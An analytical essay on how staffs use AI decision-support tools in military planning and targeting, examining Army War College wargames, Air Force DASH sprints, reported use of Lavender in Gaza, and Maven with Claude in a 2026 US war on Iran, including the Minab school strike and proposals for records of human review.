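Language models can also draft the plan itself. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), both officers at the US Army War College, describe two events held there. On 18 July 2025, students on a course for theatre army staff played a game set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of problems in earlier games. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan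 for a solution.

The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The team members realised this half an hour into play, yet one still answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the plan anchored the team members' thinking, delayed the necessary changes and nearly made them lose the game.

In the aircraft task, a participant who distrusted the advice could keep the first answer. Here, a player used the software's approval as an argument after the team had found a fault. An experiment on individuals could not have revealed this. But the remark came from one person, human teams also cling to their first plan, and the article does not compare how long teams with and without Donovan took to drop a bad one.

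In the other event, on 1 July, new Army strategists drafted US policy after an imagined Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation, so they did not just copy it. Neither the strategists nor the software mentioned Taiwan, and a human facilitator had to point out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI, by design, cannot reason about unprecedented situations.

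One omission is weak evidence for such a broad claim. People have written a great deal about China and Taiwan, the students also missed the connection, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The episode is better evidence that, in practice, a staff can mistake its software's agreement for confirmation when both have missed the same thing.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They advise planners to think about a problem before prompting the software, to make models fail in training so that users see the models' limits, and to stop using the models when the staff no longer understand their own plan. The Pacific game suggests that delaying use of the software may not be enough, since that team began without it and still adopted its plan. Planners might be better able to resist the software's plan if they had to write down their own first.

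A 2026 trial at the same college came closer to this. Replying to a listener on the page for the U.S. Army War College podcast *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026), staff wrote that an international student had a team of AI agents plan in parallel with a human team. The plans were "broadly similar", though they differed in emphasis and varied greatly in detail. The similarity could mean that the agents were as good as the officers or that both groups overlooked the same things. Still, parallel planning protects the human team from anchoring on the agents' plans, and a commander can use the differences between the plans to decide where to ask questions.

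### Faster plans for air battles

The US Air Force has published more numbers. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, together with software companies for two weeks. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* covers the first sprint, held in April 2025. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports figures from Major General Robert Claude for the second, held in July. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the official account of the third, held in September.

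| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve varied battle problems | Match a weapon to a target | Draft courses of action |
| Comparison | Staff without AI, then with it | Operators and software | People and software |
| Speed | Seven times as fast with AI | 16 minutes against 8 seconds | About 19 minutes against less than one |
| Options | Three times as many valid solutions with AI | 3 against 10 | Software produced more |
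| Errors | Software about the same as people | Software about the same as people | 48% of human plans viable, 97% for the best software |

In DASH 1, the same staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so part of the gain may have come from practice. The organisers could have tested this by having half the teams use AI first.

Reported figures for DASH 2 differ. Claude's figures imply that the software was 120 times as fast and produced about three times as many options. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told DefenseScoop that it was sixteen times as fast and produced thirty times as many (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Claude and Ohlund may have been measuring different things. Claude also said that some options were not viable, such as an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a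 cloudy day.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 options per problem, with three minutes to consider them. Nobody can read that many in that time, so the operator depends on the software's ranking. The error rate among the few top-ranked options therefore matters most, and it could be higher than the average over all 6,000.

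More options can still help. One battle manager told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of sending a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew, so he valued software that would suggest options he wouldn't have considered. This counts against the prediction that ranked lists make staff consider fewer alternatives, although nobody reported how often operators chose something outside the list.

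DASH 3 has the most impressive result but also the most caveats, most of which Ohlund gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress, after about 20 pages of reading. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. The Air Force compared that one tool with typical human performance. Drafting a course of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

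The 97% also measures the software alone, and a team using it could do better or worse. A lieutenant who took part described some outputs as "80% solutions" that made a good foundation, which suggests that people improved them. But people who wrote viable plans only half the time might struggle to spot the three in every hundred software plans that aren't viable. Human checking may be weakest on the unfamiliar problems where the software helps most.

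### Several tools at once

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools from different companies. The first identified what was on the battlefield, the second matched weapons and other capabilities to it, and the third wrote courses of action. An officer quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) said one tasking had taken his team up to an hour, and that they completed five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and gave no error rates.

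Errors matter more when tools work in a chain. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A person checking the first tool's output before it reached the second could stop a grain store from becoming a target, but would slow the chain down.

The July 2026 sprint was more realistic in that the rules of engagement changed during play. Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that participants could see measurements of the process after each run, but the published account has no error rates either. Ohlund wants future experiments to set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Pfaff calls such problems mysteries, and a percentage of viable plans will be much harder to calculate for them.

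### What the organisers counted

All the main participants had reasons to publicise the speed, though this does not make the numbers false. The Air Force team that develops these tools ran the sprints with the service's own research laboratory, and Air Force public affairs staff wrote the official accounts. The companies remained anonymous and kept their intellectual property, and the results help the Air Force decide what software to buy. For Maven, contracts under one Army Research Laboratory programme supplied 70% of the funding, and some companies worked at a loss in the hope of improving the system. In the sprints, company engineers often sat next to the operators, and a headquarters at war may not have that help.

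The choice of measure also affects the software. According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the 18th Airborne Corps, judged Maven's developers by how efficiently the corps could target. That standard left them free to drop ideas that didn't work, but it also rewarded any change that sped up targeting, including changes that left analysts less to look at.

Strike B would be faster than strike A. If the analyst in strike A spent four minutes on the footage, found grain trailers and removed the depot from the target list, an exercise that counted only minutes and targets would record a delay and one fewer target.

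The analyst's work would count as a success only if the organisers had deliberately included a farm among the command posts and recorded who noticed. They could plant such errors in every exercise and compare how many the staff catch with and without the software. They could also ask experienced officers to grade the plans without knowing whether people, software or both had produced them. CSET already recommends certifying units regularly on their use of decision support, and the pass mark could include a minimum share of planted errors caught.

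## What the wartime record shows about who decides

The organisers of an exercise can test people directly, for example by hiding a farm among the command posts and counting how many notice. In a war, outsiders usually learn how a force divided work between people and AI only after something has gone badly wrong, through leaks, denials and slow official inquiries. The wartime record is therefore tilted towards failures, but it is the only evidence of how people use these tools in real strikes.

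### Two opposite failures

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The US Navy's investigation found that crew members nevertheless reported a descending aircraft with a military code, and the captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, believed them. The display didn't directly show whether an aircraft was climbing, so a sailor had to compare one altitude reading with the next. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that inquiries blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

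During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The operators had very little time and relied on the classifications, and they shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

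Relying more on the machine might have saved the passengers of Flight 655, but the airmen might have lived if its operators had relied on it less. People took part in all three decisions, so a rule that only required human involvement would not have prevented any of them.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has reportedly used two AI tools to nominate targets in Gaza. The Gospel proposed buildings, and Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender anonymously to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. They also said the army checked a sample, found the software right about 90% of the time, and then let officers adopt its lists without examining why it had picked each person.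 One officer described spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

Checking only that a target is male removes very few errors. If ten of every hundred names are wrong, the check catches only the women among those ten. A man with the same name or nickname as a militant would pass.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about what to call the program and partly about practice. The military could have such a rule even if some officers spend 20 seconds on the examination. Neither side has published records showing how common these short checks were.

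Other parts of the reporting described choices commanders had made beforehand. One of the officers told +972 that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, because superiors kept demanding more. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued at the start of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. If these accounts are accurate, commanders decided a great deal, but they did so for many strikes at once, accepting an error rate and a number of civilian deaths before anyone had looked at a particular person.

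This may also explain why the reports from Gaza seem to conflict with the experiment in which Israeli personnel were warier of software than of human intelligence officers. An officer who distrusts a list may still approve the names on it in seconds if superiors have already declared the list good enough.

Evidence from Ukraine is thinner. Its Delta system puts drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports on a shared map, but public descriptions cover what the map displays in much more detail than who verifies it. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. That comment is about drone guidance, not a headquarters tool, but it suggests that people in Ukraine still do most of the work of finding hidden targets.

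The same article cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the American Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe the software that the United States used in war in 2026.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that the Maven Smart System helped them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, reports that Maven was involved in almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that the system had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours.

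Stanley also reported a fourfold increase in users. Unless existing users left, about three in four were new and would have had little time to learn where the software fails.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the American campaign, promised in a March video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He did not name the systems or describe what the humans see before they decide. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* similarly distinguished AI that supports the process from AI that controls it.

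Press accounts give more detail but disagree about AI's role in choosing targets. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. A former senior defence official described a more limited role in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. In that account, specialist analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance, and planners later use Maven, sometimes with Claude, to generate lists from the database of these targets. The planners can adjust a list to favour, for example, nearer targets or those they are more likely to destroy. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence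 officers.

"Suggesting targets" could therefore mean finding new buildings or pulling old ones out of a database that people had filled. Here is how the reports divide the work:

| Step | Who or what reportedly did it |
|---|---|
| Designating a building as a possible target | Specialist analysts, often years earlier (RSN) |
| Keeping its record up to date | The Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff (The Washington Post) |
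| Drawing up and ranking the strike list | Maven, with Claude (The Washington Post); planners using both (RSN) |
| Producing coordinates | Maven (The Washington Post); for the school in Minab, officers at Central Command (The New York Times) |
| Choosing a weapon | Planners, with Maven's help (Klare) |
| Vetting and legal review | Intelligence staff and legal advisers (The Washington Post) |
| Approving | Usually a three-star commander, or someone higher for sensitive targets (The Washington Post) |
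| Assessing the damage | AI tools (The Washington Post) and analysts (Cohen) |

The row on weapons relies on *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), which cites senior American officials. The two accounts of who produced the coordinates may both be right, since officers could have taken them from Maven, but responsibility for an error would differ between them.

The disagreement also affects broader arguments about AI in war. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that AI "reaches the verdict itself", faster than anyone can question it. That description would fit a system that finds a building and labels it hostile, but it fits less well if analysts labeled the building hostile years ago and the software only moved it up a list.

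### What the tempo can and cannot show

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds:

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets ≈ 86 seconds per target

Proper checks may still have been possible, because 86 seconds is the interval between targets for the whole force, which has many people working at once. If twenty teams shared the list equally, each would have about 29 minutes per target. If the same teams had also worked around the clock for the ten days before the war, each would have had more than five hours per target.

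The Israeli military said that the two countries had prepared by spending "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists, according to The Washington Post. Those hours were spread over very long lists. By 11 March, Israel had struck 3,400 targets and the United States 5,500. If "thousands" meant 5,000 working hours, and those hours covered only the 8,900 targets struck by then, the average was about 34 minutes per target. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, because nobody has said whose hours these were.

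If American forces hit roughly 1,000 of their 5,500 targets on the first day, they averaged between 400 and 450 a day for the rest of that period, less than half the opening rate. One would expect this slowdown from a force that began with a prepared list. Checking may have become harder later, despite the slower pace, because the force had to find new targets. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that commanders tend to exhaust their list after about two weeks and then start demanding more. By July, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted.

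Long preparation doesn't guarantee careful checking either. A building's use can change during ten years in the database without anyone updating the entry, even though there was plenty of time to review it.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard. At least one American missile hit the school on the first day of the war, while parents were collecting their children. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead. AP (2026) reports that the group's count includes 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials have given totals of up to 175.

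The building had once belonged to the base, but satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence separated the two by 2016. The images also show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. According to press reports summarised in a July 2026 U.S. Senate letter with 25 signatories, an intelligence analyst recorded as early as 2019 that the former naval building now looked like a school. But the analyst wrote this in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years without correcting the database.

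The Defense Intelligence Agency's record therefore still labelled the building a military target when Central Command received it, and officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates. An American official told AP that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. The no-strike list is the usual safeguard against this, but Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that staff there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the office had stopped its work to update the list.

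Commanders apparently had one more chance to catch the mistake. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the CNN journalist Cohen reports that the databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays the earlier CNN story, describes repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again.

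In September, independent experts working for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the "intended point of impact" and was not hit by a stray missile. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The finding about the aim is compatible with the reports that the school was mislabeled, because a force that believes a school is a naval building will aim at it. Such a mistake does not settle the legal issue, because the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

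### Old intelligence, ignored warnings or reliance on AI

O'Connor lists three causes that American officials have reportedly given for the strike: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. All three can be true at once, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation. It comes from people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, several news organisations have reported it separately, and satellite images are consistent with it. It also has a precedent that did not involve AI: in 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. In the invented depot strike, the analyst,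 the lawyer and the commander likewise each relied on a check that nobody had made.

The claim that commanders ignored warnings depends on CNN's anonymous sources, who may have their own reasons for blaming senior commanders. If the sources are right, Minab combined the two older failures, because people relied on a wrong label, as the Patriot operators did, and overrode correct information from a system, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. The second failure suggests that automation bias isn't the full explanation, because commanders who defer to a computer would have heeded its warnings.

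How bad a decision it was to bypass the warnings depends on how many of the thousand first-day targets carried one, and nobody has published that number. If twenty did, the staff could have rechecked them in an afternoon. If eight hundred did, the warning did little to distinguish one target from another, and the realistic choice was between a much shorter list and a later attack. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning a war whose start date it chose. The administration was therefore at least partly responsible for the shortage of time.

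Of the possible direct causes, reliance on AI has the least support. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but officials told The New York Times in March that human error was more likely. A former senior defence official cautioned The Washington Post against blaming Maven, saying it would be surprising if the facility was not already on a target list.

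But those officials were describing preliminary findings, a month before the investigator submitted a report, and they seem to have been answering a narrow question about whether software had mislabelled the building. Software could have contributed even if it didn't mislabel the building. Three people familiar with the vetting process told The Washington Post that, given the operation's speed and scale, older targets may not have received updated vetting. Another said that the volume of targets moving through the database could have overwhelmed the staff. If Maven made a first day of that size possible, it also increased the number of old records that somebody had to recheck. Shereshevsky and Shany make the same argument about volume, except that they assume each strike is carefully checked.

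To test it, an investigator would have to estimate how many targets the force would have struck on the first day without Maven, whether the base in Minab would have been among them, and whether analysts would have used the extra time to look at recent images. It is not obvious that they would have caught the error, since reviewers working without the time pressure of war had already missed the school several times.

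Congress has so far focused on the AI. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill introduced in July that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. At Minab, the obvious non-AI source was the Defense Intelligence Agency's record, which would have supported the mistaken target. To prevent a repeat, the second source would have to be recent and independent of the first. The bill would also require human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, but by all accounts people approved the Minab strike.

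Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on AI at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, proposes using the software differently, to expose false assumptions. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI will speed up such errors if it merely copies what militaries already do. A program that compared each record with the latest satellite image might have detected that the watchtowers had gone and that there was now a sports field. But according to Lewis, militaries rarely ask for such features, and so they don't get them. The software would also need to be able to hold a target back until someone looked at it, since commanders at Minab could apparently click past a warning.

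### What the companies know

Palantir, which makes Maven, has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September 2026 article "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery". This is consistent with the leaked findings, but it offers limited reassurance while the records that might contain such evidence remain secret.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but also that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used". In its March lawsuit over the Pentagon's measures against it, the company had cited media reports for the claim that the military used its tools in attacking Iran. In Washington Technology's "The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots", an Anthropic official said the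 company's chief worry was that it had not validated the model for compiling target lists. The company had no way of knowing how the military used the model, and learned only afterwards that its tools had helped to plan the January raid into Venezuela.

If planners did use Claude to generate lists, as RSN's source says, they may have been using it for a task its maker had never shown it could do reliably. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both the system's abilities and their own responsibility for its effects. The company knew what it had tested but could not see how planners used the system, and nobody has said whether the planners knew what the company had tested. A former senior military official guessed that companies might have had only one or two staff on site to help users, if any, whereas engineers sat beside the soldiers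 during the exercises with Maven.

### The inquiry and the missing records

By 26 November 2026, when O'Connor's article appeared, the Pentagon had still not released its findings on Minab. The military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. According to Cohen's sources, commanders never ordered the usual third stage, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence, and it had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN, however, that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. The general in charge submitted the investigation's findings to Central Command in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

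President Trump told Fox News in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report. By comparison, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon explained what had happened and accepted responsibility in less than a month.

Members of Congress have asked many of the right questions. In March, Jacobs, Ansari and Crow asked whether and when people review the AI's output, and whether anyone verified this target. In another letter, senators asked which level of command had authorised the strike (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kaine (2026) asked how analysts report a concern about a target and what happens next, which in this case may matter more than anything about AI. Yet the leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI in the Iran strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense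 Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Rob Wittman, a member of the Armed Services Committee, was nevertheless confident that a human was in the loop.

Wittman is probably right, but the loop terms cover only the last step. These records would show much more:

| Record | What it would help to establish | What is public about the Iran war |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of each target | Whether people or software first proposed it | Conflicting press accounts |
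| Approval logs, with times and the files each person opened | How long people looked, and at what | Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision |
| Rejections at each step, with reasons | Whether vetting removed anything, and who removed it | No figures |
| Staff on each shift, and how many targets they handled | How much time they had per target | A report that the military was adding analysts |
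| Age of the intelligence at approval | How much of the list someone had rechecked | Reports that some was years old |
| Warnings shown and bypassed | Whether commanders made an exception or a habit of it | Anonymous accounts, with no count |
| Findings after each strike | How often the label was wrong | Investigations by journalists, Airwars and the UN experts, mostly of the worst cases |

No single piece of evidence would be enough to show who decided. A log might show that a reviewer had a file open for half an hour, but not whether they were reading it. A low rejection rate could mean that staff approved targets without scrutiny, or that analysts had removed the bad ones weeks before. Investigators would need to compare the rejections with what was later found at each site.

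The military could publish some of this without exposing its sources. An amendment proposed by Ansari (2026) would require an unclassified report on the accuracy of the AI tools used, their false positives and false negatives, and any targeting decisions they made without human confirmation. For Minab, the most useful addition would be the number of first-day targets that carried a warning about old intelligence, and how many of those someone rechecked before launch.
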